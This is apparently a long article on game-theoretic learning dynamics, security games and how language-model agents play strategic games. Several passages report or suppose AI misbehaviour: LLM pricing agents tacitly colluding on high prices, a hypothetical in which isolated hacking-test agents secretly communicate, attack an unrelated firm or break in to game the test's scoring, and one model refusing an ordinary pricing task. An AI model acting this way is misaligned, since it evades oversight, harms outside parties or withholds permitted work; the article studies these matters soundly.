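Forgetting also helps. If both sides shrink the logarithms of their odds by 5% a day before adding the new results, they spiral inwards and settle with coverage of 0.69 and a strike probability of 0.38. With that coverage, the defender loses at most 2.08. A small error remains permanently, because each side ends up playing a quantal response with a precision of 2 (the step size divided by the rate of forgetting). Forgetting less than about 2% a day does not stop the outward drift.

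### Algorithms whose latest strategies settle

*Last-iterate convergence* means that the players' current strategies approach an equilibrium, not just their average strategies over time. *Optimistic* algorithms achieve this in zero-sum games by having each player predict that the next round's payoffs will resemble the last round's. Each player counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts those from the round before. In the two-target game with a step size of 0.1, this makes each loop of the strategies near the equilibrium about half as wide as the previous one.

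Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, list optimistic mirror descent and the extra-gradient method among the algorithms proven to converge in zero-sum games. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves that another variant converges when the equilibrium is unique. With this variant, the distance to the equilibrium falls in every round until the players are close, and each later round contracts it further.

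A defender may not be able to use these results, because it cannot choose the attacker's algorithm. If only the guard is optimistic, the loops in the two-target game grow slowly instead of shrinking, each about 3% wider than the last near the equilibrium. Real players also see each other's individual actions, not the probabilities of choosing them. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) analyses ordinary multiplicative weights under that condition and finds that average strategies still end up near an equilibrium, while a player's current strategy can come close to always choosing the same action.

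### Why no rule works in every game

Outside zero-sum games, researchers spent decades looking for a learning rule that always leads to a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, explain why they failed. A rule is *uncoupled* if the way a player changes its strategy depends on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Almost every natural learning rule is uncoupled, since people can see what others do more easily than why they do it. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Their proof covers rules that are deterministic and smooth, run in continuous time, respond only to the current state, and pull play firmly back to the equilibrium after small disturbances.

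One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. It works like this:

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. Player 1 now has to use slightly different odds to keep player 3 indifferent, so the equilibrium moves to, say, (0.51, 0.5, 0.5).
2. A rule that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at rest there.
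3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule also leaves player 1 at rest at (0.51, 0.5, 0.5) in the original game, although that point is not an equilibrium of it.
4. Player 1 therefore has no tendency to correct its own deviations, and by the same argument neither do the others.

Learning converges to the equilibrium only if a small cloud of starting points around it shrinks. If no player corrects its own deviations, the cloud can stretch in one direction and narrow in another, but its volume near the equilibrium cannot shrink.

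The theorem does not apply to the two-target game, which is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's, and Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules converge there. Uncoupled rules also converge in two-player *potential games*, where a single function tracks what each player gains by switching actions, and in games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out dominated actions.

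Learning players can also reach an equilibrium by randomizing. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell give a rule that uses only the last two rounds. A player repeats its action if everyone has just repeated theirs and its own was a best response. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Whenever the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, play eventually reaches one and stays there. But the players find it by blind search. With two players, ten actions each and one such equilibrium, they have to hit it by chance twice in a row, which takes roughly 10,000 rounds. With five players, it takes about 10 billion. Players need a longer memory to reach equilibria in mixed strategies.

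### Rules that know everyone's payoffs

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that in some games, using all the payoffs is not enough to make a learning rule converge. The theorem covers deterministic, continuous rules under which players who start at a Nash equilibrium stay there. A rule counts as convergent only if some function of the players' strategies always falls during play until they reach an equilibrium, and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

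In their example, two players have three actions each and the equilibria form a closed ring. If some quantity always decreased during play until play reached the ring, the whole space of strategies would shrink smoothly onto a thin band around the ring. This is impossible because the band has a hole and the space does not, just as a drumhead cannot shrink onto its rim without tearing.

Games with a ring of equilibria are exceptional, and a tiny change in the payoffs usually breaks up the ring. In ordinary, *nondegenerate* games, a convergent rule does exist. It picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it, but this is a poor model of learning because someone has to find the equilibrium first. Milionis and colleagues also have a version of their theorem for approximate equilibria. It covers a range of games rather than just an exceptional case, but it assumes that play stops at every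 approximate equilibrium. In their 2022 preprint, this version covers errors up to about 0.09, on payoffs between 0 and 1. Neither theorem covers rules that move at random.

Finding an equilibrium is itself hard. For two-player games it is *PPAD-complete*, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD, and no such method is known. Finding a close approximation is just as hard. If no fast method exists, no learning rule whose steps are quick to compute can reach equilibrium in every game within a reasonable number of rounds.

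Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that unless all PPAD problems are easy, no learning rule with quickly computed steps can reach an equilibrium, even in exponentially many steps. They prove this for the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium. One step of that rule gives a line with an equilibrium on it, and they show how to search a line quickly, so computing the step must be as hard as finding the equilibrium. They also prove a weaker version for any rule with an easily computed height function. The general conjecture is open, and they argue that the usual proof method, which treats the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle it.

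These hardness results don't apply to standard security games. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the defender's Nash strategies in those games are the minimax strategies of a related zero-sum game, which we can find with linear programming. The hardness matters more when several defenders with different aims share a network, or when several attackers compete.

### How common chaos is

A learning process is *chaotic* if it follows a fixed rule but tiny differences at the start grow until two runs look unrelated. Sanders, Farmer and Galla looked for chaos in games with randomly drawn payoffs in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2018). Their players use what amounts to multiplicative weights with forgetting, and the forgetting pulls play back towards the middle, as it does in the two-target game.

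In sample runs with three players, 20 actions each and payoffs that partly conflict, play soon settled when the players forgot 10% of what they had learned each round. At 3.8% play repeated in a cycle, and at 3.7% it was chaotic. At 1%, the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to $10^{20}$ over time.

Galla and Farmer mapped the two-player case in 2013. Play settled at a single point when the players had short memories and strongly opposed interests. With longer memories and less direct conflict, play could cycle or become chaotic. When the players' interests were aligned, there were many points where play could settle. Sanders and colleagues calculate that as the number of players grows, the range of conditions under which play reliably settles at one point shrinks towards nothing.

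The calculation is for games with very many actions and no structure. Security games have a lot of structure, because the attacker's payoff from a target depends only on that target's coverage. So these results are a good reason not to assume convergence in a large game with many learners, but a poor estimate of how often a patrol game would become chaotic. Even when play settles, the learners' forgetting means it generally settles at a quantal response point, not exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

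### What low regret leaves out

Theorists often respond by replacing Nash equilibrium with coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker target that no-regret learners do reach. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) argues that this weaker target allows behaviour that no sensible player would choose.

For example, suppose two patrol boats each search one of two bays every night. Each gets 1 if they pick the same bay and −1 if they don't. Either boat can also burn a flare, which lowers its own payoff by 0.1 and has no other effect. If the boats alternate between the bays, always together and always burning flares, each gets 0.9 a night. A boat that had instead gone to the same bay every night without a flare would have met the other only half the time, for an average of 0. So neither boat has any regret, even though both lose 0.1 every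 night by burning flares.

Burning the flare is *strictly dominated*, because going to the same bay without it always gives a higher payoff. Piliouras and colleagues prove that learning players can use dominated strategies even in games where coarse correlated equilibria are usually considered good outcomes, such as congestion games, in which players choose between shared roads or machines that slow down with use. In their construction, all the players have rapidly vanishing regret and play dominated strategies in every round.

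However, the theorem relies on learning algorithms chosen to produce this result. In the example, each boat would need a rule like "keep up the pattern for as long as the other boat does, and otherwise use multiplicative weights". Plain multiplicative weights would soon drop the flare, because the same action without it always has a higher total. The waste also shows up as swap regret. The theorem shows that low regret is a weak test of whether an agent plays well, which is useful to know when buying one, but it does not show that ordinary learners burn flares.

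Play can be unpredictable even when players' swap regret vanishes. Piliouras and colleagues construct six-player games, with two actions per player, in which swap regret vanishes quickly and average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, but play itself is chaotic. The chaos occurs only if the players start in exactly matched pairs. When the researchers added a little noise to break the symmetry, play moved to one of several cycles, depending on the noise.

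Their result about crowds seems more relevant in practice. Many drivers choose each day between two identical roads, where the delay grows as the $k$-th power of traffic. In equilibrium, half take each road. If everyone learns by multiplicative weights with a fixed step that is too large, most of the crowd switches each day to the road that was emptier the day before, making it the busy one. With everyone on one road, each driver meets twice as much traffic as in equilibrium, so the total delay is up to $2^k$ times the minimum, or eight times for $k = 3$.

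With 100 drivers and $k = 3$, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a low learning rate, above about 0.000005 in the paper's units. Anyone who knew the number of drivers and the delay formula could set a safe rate, but Piliouras and colleagues doubt that independent drivers would. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* finds the same problem when learning rates differ. Two groups, one learning three times as fast as the other, settle at low overall rates and become unstable or chaotic at higher ones. Smugglers who each avoid the crowded crossing might behave the same way.

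Much of the paper concerns the *price of anarchy*, the ratio between the total cost in the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible total cost. Piliouras and colleagues show that in standard examples the worst equilibrium is unstable, so learners would almost never end up there. Equilibrium analysis can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. They conclude that theorists should study the paths that learners take. That seems right for crowds and for games with many players. But their theorems don't weaken the guarantee about average coverage for one defender and one attacker with opposed interests.

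Georgios Piliouras and Luke Marris worked on both this paper and the incentive-design network described in the previous section. That network scores its contracts and taxes at correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and the criticism applies most directly to the coarse correlated ones. A contract that scores well at such an equilibrium may depend on agents taking actions that each of them could immediately improve on.

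### Training attacker and defender together

Computer security is well suited to training both attacker and defender in simulation, because a simulated network can be attacked millions of times at no risk. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2025) models the defence of an organisation's IT system as a game in which each side has only partial information. The defender sees alerts, many of them false, and must decide when to act.

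Hammar and Stadler train both sides with a form of fictitious play, in which each side chooses its best response to the other's past play. The training happens in simulation, so nobody is harmed if the strategies cycle instead of settling. Because the computation grows exponentially with the number of machines, they split the game into smaller games that computers can solve in parallel.

They also prove that best responses in these smaller games have a *threshold* form. For example, a defender acts once its belief that an attack is under way passes a certain level. The inspection game had a similar threshold. The right level is harder to find in a network, because waiting brings more alerts and therefore better information. But searching for a few thresholds is far easier than searching over every possible reaction to every history of alerts.

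The researchers then tested the learned strategies on a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the real system. They report that the strategies approximate an equilibrium and that their method clearly outperforms a leading alternative. According to *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023), an earlier version of the work, the alternative made little progress in the time the new method took to get close to the best strategy.

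How much this should reassure an operator depends on the method used to measure closeness to equilibrium. The measurement requires finding a best response to the defender's strategy, and a weak search makes the defender look safer than it is. The threshold results help because they make a thorough search more feasible.

The defender may also fail against attackers who were absent from training. The minimax guarantee covers them only if the game is zero-sum, the learned strategy is minimax and the attackers keep to the moves in the model. Real intruders have moves that no model includes, and they may set off alerts at different rates from the simulated ones. An operator could test the defender on the twin by freezing it, training a new attacker against it from scratch, and then hiring human testers to try to break in by any means.

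## How pre-trained agents play

The attackers in Hammar and Stadler's simulations trained in the game they went on to play. A language model usually has no such practice. Its developers first train it to predict text, much of it written by people, and then to give answers that users like. By the time someone asks it to guard a network or set a price, it already has habits. Whether the theory covers such an agent depends on six premises, each of which supports results from earlier sections:

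| Premise | A result that relies on it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's payoffs stay the same | Working out those payoffs from past attacks |
| The attacker notices small differences in payoff | Breaking a tie with a small shift of coverage |
| A learner keeps to one learning rule | Steering it to get more than the Stackelberg value |
| The two sides choose independently | Limiting the average loss to 2 in the two-target game |
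| The defender knows every possible action | Solving one linear program for each target |
| The defender knows who is playing | Finding the best commitment against a single attacker |

### Payoffs that depend on the wording

A model trained on thousands of accounts of arms races may respond to the kind of story a game is set in, as well as to the payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision.

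Each scenario has the structure of one of six simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt. In *chicken*, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. In *battle of the sexes*, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Each model played both sides, choosing once per side without communicating. The table shows how often selected models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff:

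| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the sexes | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 68% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 45% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 40% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 57% | 31% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 50% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 47% | 57% | 61% |

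In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 2,009 scenarios, the figures were 62% overall and 44% in prisoner's dilemmas. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may play differently.

In a prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, so Claude Opus 4.5 almost never played the equilibrium. This alone doesn't contradict the first premise. A model whose preferences count both players' payoffs equally may cooperate because that is its best response, and an opponent could plan for that. Planning is much harder if those preferences change with the wording.

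To test this, Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the same stories. In prisoner's dilemmas and chicken, the share of equilibrium outcomes rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 points. This latter share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and a few other models, hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Adding numbers should not have mattered in a prisoner's dilemma, because the ranking of outcomes determines the equilibrium and the stories already gave that ranking.

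When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, play matched the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas on average. This bigger change is harder to interpret, because a model that cooperates out of concern for the people in a story has no reason to do so when the story is removed.

Wording can also outweigh incentives. In a further test with six models, Cobben and colleagues added text about a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player, and the share of best outcomes rose from 62% to 93%. Prisoner's dilemmas make up 32% of the scenarios, so both sides must have cooperated in at least 78% of them for the overall share to reach 93%. But a recommendation gives a player no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better for a player whatever the other side does. The models were probably following the mediator's recommendations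 rather than responding to incentives, though this is still useful to a designer.

The language of the prompt also affects how a model plays. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) gave four models a zero-sum game with the same structure as guarding two equally valuable targets. They wrote the prompts in five languages and told each agent to be cooperative or selfish. A model might make the same choice almost every time in one language and vary it in another, with no clear pattern. The models were from 2024, and the paper's methods and results sections list slightly different ones, so its rankings of models are unreliable.

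Payoffs inferred from a model's past attacks may hold only for the prompt the model was given during those attacks, and the defender will probably never see that prompt. A defender that plays maximin avoids this problem because it needs to know only its own payoffs.

### Large gains that models miss

In the four-target game, the defender steered the attacker to target 1 by making it just over 0.02 better than the others. The experiments here did not test differences that small, but in pricing experiments models have missed gains many times larger.

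Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models run four competing shops for 200 rounds. Each model set a price every round and saw recent prices and its own sales and profits. It could not communicate with the others, and nobody told it how demand depended on price. If the game lasted one round, the equilibrium price would be 1.33. A single owner of all four shops would charge 2.05. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and ran each market 20 times:

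| All four shops run by | Average price | Profit, from equilibrium (0%) to single owner (100%) | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |

The GPT shops usually earned less than they would have at equilibrium because they charged so much that customers stopped buying. Their written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other shops' prices.

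In four of the Gemini runs, all the shops stayed at 3.00, where each earned about 0.034 per round. Lee's demand formula implies that a shop that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54 in that round, or 16 times as much. The agents wrote in their notes that this was a stable equilibrium in which no shop had a reason to change its price. Like the burglar who never learns that the camera is a dummy, they held a false belief and their own behaviour kept them from finding out that it was false. They may have cared about profit but explored too little to find a more profitable price. Models with reasoning switched on might do better.

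It would be easy to test directly how a model responds to small differences in expected payoff. In the two-target game, a model playing the attacker could be shown a guard that covers A with probability 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 or 0.75, with each case repeated many times in separate conversations. Compared with striking B, striking A is then worth 0.6 more, 0.15 more, 0.3 less or 0.75 less, respectively. If the model strikes A gradually less often across the four cases, quantal response may describe it well. If the frequency doesn't change, its choices depend on something other than expected payoff.

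### Learning rules that change

Steering an opponent requires knowing how it will react later in the game. In Lee's markets, the shops' reactions changed after about 30 rounds. Early on, if the cheapest rival was 0.10 below a Gemini shop, the shop typically cut its own price by about 0.04 in the next round. Later it cut by only about 0.005. Claude shops also adjusted at first and then almost stopped. A planner who studied either model for the first 30 rounds would have greatly overestimated how much it would adjust its prices in the next 170.

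In some agents, part of the learning rule is text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied GPT-4 agents that each ran one of two competing firms for 300 rounds. After every round, each agent wrote plans and insights for the next. When the researchers reset the experiment to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agents set substantially higher prices. So someone who can edit an agent's notes can change how it responds to rivals without changing the model. In a test with a single seller, erasing the notes every round cut the number of runs that found the best price from all 12 to 6.

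The initial instructions also affected prices. One prompt repeated that the agent should maximise long-run profit, while another mentioned that lower prices bring more sales. Both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium, but prices were higher with the first. The second prompt added no new information, since agents given the first prompt wrote in all 20 tests that lower prices bring more sales.

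Telling agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, with an average price of 1.685 compared with 1.689 without that instruction. In theory, impatient sellers should find it harder to keep prices high because they care less about being punished later. The instruction didn't say how impatient to be, and there were only 12 runs, so this is weak evidence. But the delay that protects a defender from a deceptive attacker works only if the attacker is impatient, and a prompt may not be enough to make an agent impatient.

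In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. Its average price was 1.79, still above the one-round equilibrium of 1.47 and below the joint-monopoly price of 1.92.

The agents were not necessarily playing badly, because high prices can be an equilibrium in a repeated game if each seller expects the others to punish a price cut. The GPT-4 agents did tend to answer cuts with cuts and increases with increases. The play of Lee's cheaper models looks less like this kind of equilibrium. A shop that drops its price to 1.50 while its three rivals charge 2.05 raises its profit for the round from 0.20 to 0.34. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini or Claude shop, that shop cut its own price in the next round only about 20% of the time, so undercutting was probably profitable. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek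 shops charged a little less than their Claude and Gemini rivals and earned more.

The evidence on regret is older. Park and colleagues tested GPT-4-era models, which mostly had falling average regret, and they suggest how pre-training could have caused this. If the training text records people who usually choose whatever has worked best so far, with some randomness, a model that imitates them will behave like *follow the perturbed leader*, a no-regret algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and picks the action with the highest result. This explanation depends on assumptions about the training data that outsiders can't check. Even if it is right, the behavior might appear only when a prompt resembles that data.

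Different models can also adapt in opposite directions. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemmas that Proverbio and colleagues ran, GPT-4o started out fairly cooperative and then defected more, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large became more cooperative.

### Copies on both sides

Game theory usually treats players as separate decision-makers, but two copies of one model share all their habits from training. In Lee's experiment, Gemini shops set an opening price of 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude shops set 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. The models generated text partly at random, so copies of the same model could have set different prices.

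Shared habits could be dangerous for a defender that relies on unpredictability. Suppose a language model picks the guard's post each day in the two-target game and guards A two days in three. An attacker who runs a copy of the model with the same prompt may be able to predict each day's post. If it always predicts correctly, it wins 3 on the days when the guard is at A and 6 on the days when the guard is at B, for an average of 4. That is twice the value of the game, even though the guard's odds are optimal. The minimax guarantee holds even if the attacker knows those odds, but it assumes that the attacker can't predict each day's post.

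The defender can avoid this by having the model propose the odds and using a secure random number generator to make each choice. This matters most for models whose choices barely vary. When Cobben and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark, 92% of choices matched the model's most common answer to the same scenario. A guard that stood at A 92% of the time would lose an average of 2.76 a day to an attacker who always struck B.

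In other games, copies can help or hurt each other. Models that both pick the first option on a list will coordinate if they see the same list. With stated payoffs, the models in the benchmark succeeded in 85% of pure coordination games, but did 10.5 points worse when the researchers randomised the order of the options. In chicken, text about a binding contract raised the rate of crashes from 6% to 38%. Each copy read that the other would swerve and often went straight. Going straight is a best response to a player who will swerve, but the copies crash if they both do it.

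Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Shops in Lee's mixed markets earned an average of 31% of the extra profit available from collusion, compared with 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. The particular combination of models mattered more than whether all the shops used the same model. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude shops reached 92%, more than either model achieved alone, while markets with one shop using a model from each of the four developers reached only 2%.

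### Unlisted actions and unexpected players

Most experiments can't test whether a defender knows every possible action, because the model is told to choose from a short list. Even then, a model may do something that isn't on the list. In one of Fish and colleagues' early tests, Claude 2.1 refused to set prices in two of its three runs.

An agent with access to a computer can write programs, contact people and look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) discusses Markov games, in which each action changes the state of a system and so affects later choices. These can represent a long intrusion better than a game with a single strike can, but someone still has to list the possible actions in each state. If the defender in the two-target game has overlooked an unguarded third target worth 5, its calculated coverage of A and B won't stop the attacker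 from winning 5 every day.

The list of players can be wrong too. Suppose a company tests agents' hacking skills by giving hundreds of them separate tasks and isolating them from each other. If the agents find a way to exchange messages, some of them could work together to attack a firm that has nothing to do with the test.

Modeling the test as hundreds of separate players, each solving its own task, would leave out both the cooperation and the victim. Treating the agents as one player would also be wrong if only some of them took part. The strongest results on security games assume an attacker who strikes one target, but many agents can attack many places at once.

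The agents might break in to find out how the test's scoring works, rather than to steal anything valuable. A firm that values its targets by what a thief could sell would misjudge such attackers. The agents could still have a consistent goal, such as scoring well, but it would come from a task the firm knew nothing about.

### Language models as defenders

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, compared language models' choices with the best Stackelberg commitment in a security game. The defender chooses security measures, such as network barriers or stronger login checks, within a budget. The attacker then takes the path through the network with the highest chance of success. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose measures for seven networks, with up to four budgets per network. The networks were based on threats such as ransomware and attacks on shop payment systems.

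All four models came close to the optimum on the four simpler networks, but there was a clear gap on the other three, which had up to 30 nodes and 44 attack paths. The models saw only high, medium or low ratings for how well each measure worked, while the optimiser used numbers. This makes the good results more impressive and may explain part of the gap. Unlike in patrol planning, the defender chooses one fixed set of measures, so the study doesn't show whether models can randomise well.

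The models were less reliable as judges of other defenders' plans. They rated deliberately poor plans 1.76 out of 6 on average, but 3.44 when the same plans were labelled "optimal defender". With that label, the poor plan beat the real optimum in 26% of comparisons, rising to 71% with a vaguer prompt and numerical scores. An organisation that uses a model to review security plans should therefore remove names and recommendations from them first.

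Malacaria and Zhang also asked the models to write programs that solve the game. All four programs found the optimal plan whenever they finished, but two ran out of time on some larger networks. The fastest took about eight times as long as a specialist solver on large networks. A defender without such a solver may be safer asking a model to write one and checking the result than asking it for a plan.

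*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) uses language models to represent the sender and recipient of a deceptive email. The example illustrates a theoretical framework, so it isn't evidence of how often such an attack would succeed. To get that kind of evidence for patrols, researchers could rerun the Los Angeles airport experiments with language models in place of the online workers and compare the results directly with the existing human data.

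### Reasoning or recall?

These results include evidence of strategic ability. When the prisoner's dilemma was presented without a story, the models usually found its equilibrium, and the choices of some of the more advanced models depended less on the order of the options. Models also chose good defences for small networks and wrote correct solvers. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied kept prices high without being told to collude.

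But the prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of reasoning because it appears in many textbooks. All 490 versions in the benchmark rank the outcomes in the same way, so a model that remembers "defect" will get every one right. Newer models also don't always play closer to equilibrium. In the story versions, GPT-5.2 cooperated less than the older GPT-4o, but Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated almost every time. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and how often it reached the best joint outcome. A model's training may affect its play more than its reasoning ability does.

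The security study also shows signs of recall. For the shop payment network, Gemini prioritized encrypting card data from end to end, which is standard advice for real shops but was not the best way to block the attack paths in that network. When Malacaria and Zhang asked for numerical scores, all four models rated Gemini's plan highest. The advice might well be right for a real shop, because the simplified network leaves out things that security experts know, but it was a failure of reasoning about the given game.

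Better tests would use games where the familiar answer is wrong. Researchers could keep the story of the two prisoners but change the prison terms so that staying silent is always better. A model that relied on its memory of the story instead of the new payoffs would still confess.

The two-target game is a harder test because the attacker's correct strategy is counterintuitive. If the targets are worth 7 and 4, the attacker should strike the one worth 4 about 64% of the time. A model that habitually goes for the more valuable target will strike it too often. A model might also calculate the 64% correctly and still strike the more valuable target nearly every time. To check for this, researchers could ask for the correct odds in one conversation and collect 200 single choices in separate ones, which is enough to estimate the model's actual odds to within about 7 percentage points.

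## Solution concepts for limited or mistaken reasoners

Nash equilibrium is a *solution concept*, a rule that picks out the strategies players will or should use. It assumes that players can work out their best responses and understand the game. Quantal response relaxes these assumptions by adding noise to each choice. Other concepts change how much effort thinking takes, what a player believes, how it expects its opponent to behave, or what it is choosing.

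### Charging players for computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a quiz about a long odd number. A player wins $2 for correctly saying whether the number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. Ordinary game theory ignores the effort of computation, so under it the player should always work out the answer, but most people would take the dollar if the number were long enough.

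In their framework, each player chooses a program instead of an action. In the simplest version, a player's payoff is

$$U_i = \mathbb{E}[u_i(a)] - c_i(M_i),$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the usual payoff from the actions $a$ and $c_i(M_i)$ is the cost of running program $M_i$, which may depend on its running time, memory or use of random numbers. The programs form a *computational Nash equilibrium* if no player could do better, after costs, by switching to another one.

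Such an equilibrium may not exist. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, and the same argument works in the two-target game. Suppose randomising lowers the guard's payoff by 0.1 a day and staying at a fixed post doesn't. Whatever the attacker's odds, one of the fixed posts does at least as well as any mixture even before the 0.1 is subtracted, so the guard never randomises in equilibrium. But then the attacker strikes the unguarded target, where the guard would rather be, so no pair of programs is stable.

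At the usual odds, the guard could gain only 0.1 by switching, so play is still close to an equilibrium. A defender who can commit should randomize, because its total loss, including the loss from randomizing, is then 2.1 a day instead of 3.

Halpern and Pass prove that finite games have an equilibrium if randomising doesn't reduce a player's payoff, but this must hold for any amount of randomising. A program that tosses a fair coin at most ten times can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/1024, so it can't cover A exactly two-thirds of the time. If further tosses reduce the payoff at all, the equilibrium disappears again, although with the nearest available coverage the defender would lose at most 2.001.

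Subtracting the effort of computing from players' payoffs can also explain cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, the usual theory predicts constant defection, yet people often cooperate. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires counting the rounds. In Halpern and Pass's example, defecting in the last round gains 2. If there are 100 rounds and each is worth 5% less to the player than the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.012 at the start. If the memory needed for counting lowers a player's payoff by more than this, it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat.

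To apply the concept, an analyst has to know how much using each program lowers each player's utility. Halpern and Pass also assume that players already know which program is best and lose no utility in finding it. This assumption is reasonable for experienced players but hard to justify for a pre-trained agent that has never seen the game.

### Best responses to a wrong model

A player can also reason perfectly from a false picture of the game. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give each player a set of candidate models, none of which has to be true. For a player who takes action $x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$, the misfit of model $\theta$ is

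$$\sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)},$$

where $Q(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of consequence $y$ and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability according to the model. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and it believes only in the candidates with the smallest misfit. The fit depends on the player's own behaviour, because that determines what data the player sees.

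Suppose the defender in the two-target game chooses a coverage each week, and the attacker sees it and responds with a precision of 0.5. The defender wrongly assumes that the attacker strikes A on a fixed share of days, whatever the coverage. The best-fitting share is the average in the defender's records. The defender wants to guard A all the time if this share is above one-third, and B all the time if it is below. At exactly one-third, the defender expects to lose 2 a day with any coverage.

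In one Berk-Nash equilibrium, the defender sets coverage at 0.82 every week. The attacker then strikes A a third of the time, so the wrong model fits the records perfectly. The defender loses 2 a day, slightly more than the 1.94 it could achieve. In another equilibrium, the defender guards only A in about 80% of weeks and only B in the rest. Strikes on A again average one-third, so the defender still expects to lose 2 a day, but it actually loses about 3.09. It could see the gap in its records, but none of its candidate models can explain it. This defender would stay wrong however much it experimented, unlike the burglar fooled by a dummy camera, who could learn the truth by trying to break in once.

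Esponda and Pouzo prove that if learning players' behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they don't show that it must settle. If the models a player considers include the true one and the data identify it, the concept reduces to Nash equilibrium. To use the concept, an analyst needs to know which models a player is willing to consider, which is difficult to find out when the player is a person and perhaps harder when it is a language model.

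### Conjectural online learning

A defender's own software is an easier case, because its designers choose the candidate models. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, apply the idea to an intruder who spreads through a computer network. Their motivating example is NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for ransomware, so many organisations prepared for extortion, although its real purpose was destruction.

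In their game, the defender sees security alerts but not which servers the attacker has taken over. At each step it can wait or restore the servers, which interrupts service. Their method, *conjectural online learning*, works like this:

1. Start with a list of candidate models, a probability for each, and a simple response strategy.
2. After each new observation, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
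3. Draw one model at random according to those probabilities, and treat it as true.
4. Use it to predict the attacker's behaviour and look a few steps ahead, assuming a return to the simple strategy afterwards. Take the action that looks best.
5. Go back to step 2.

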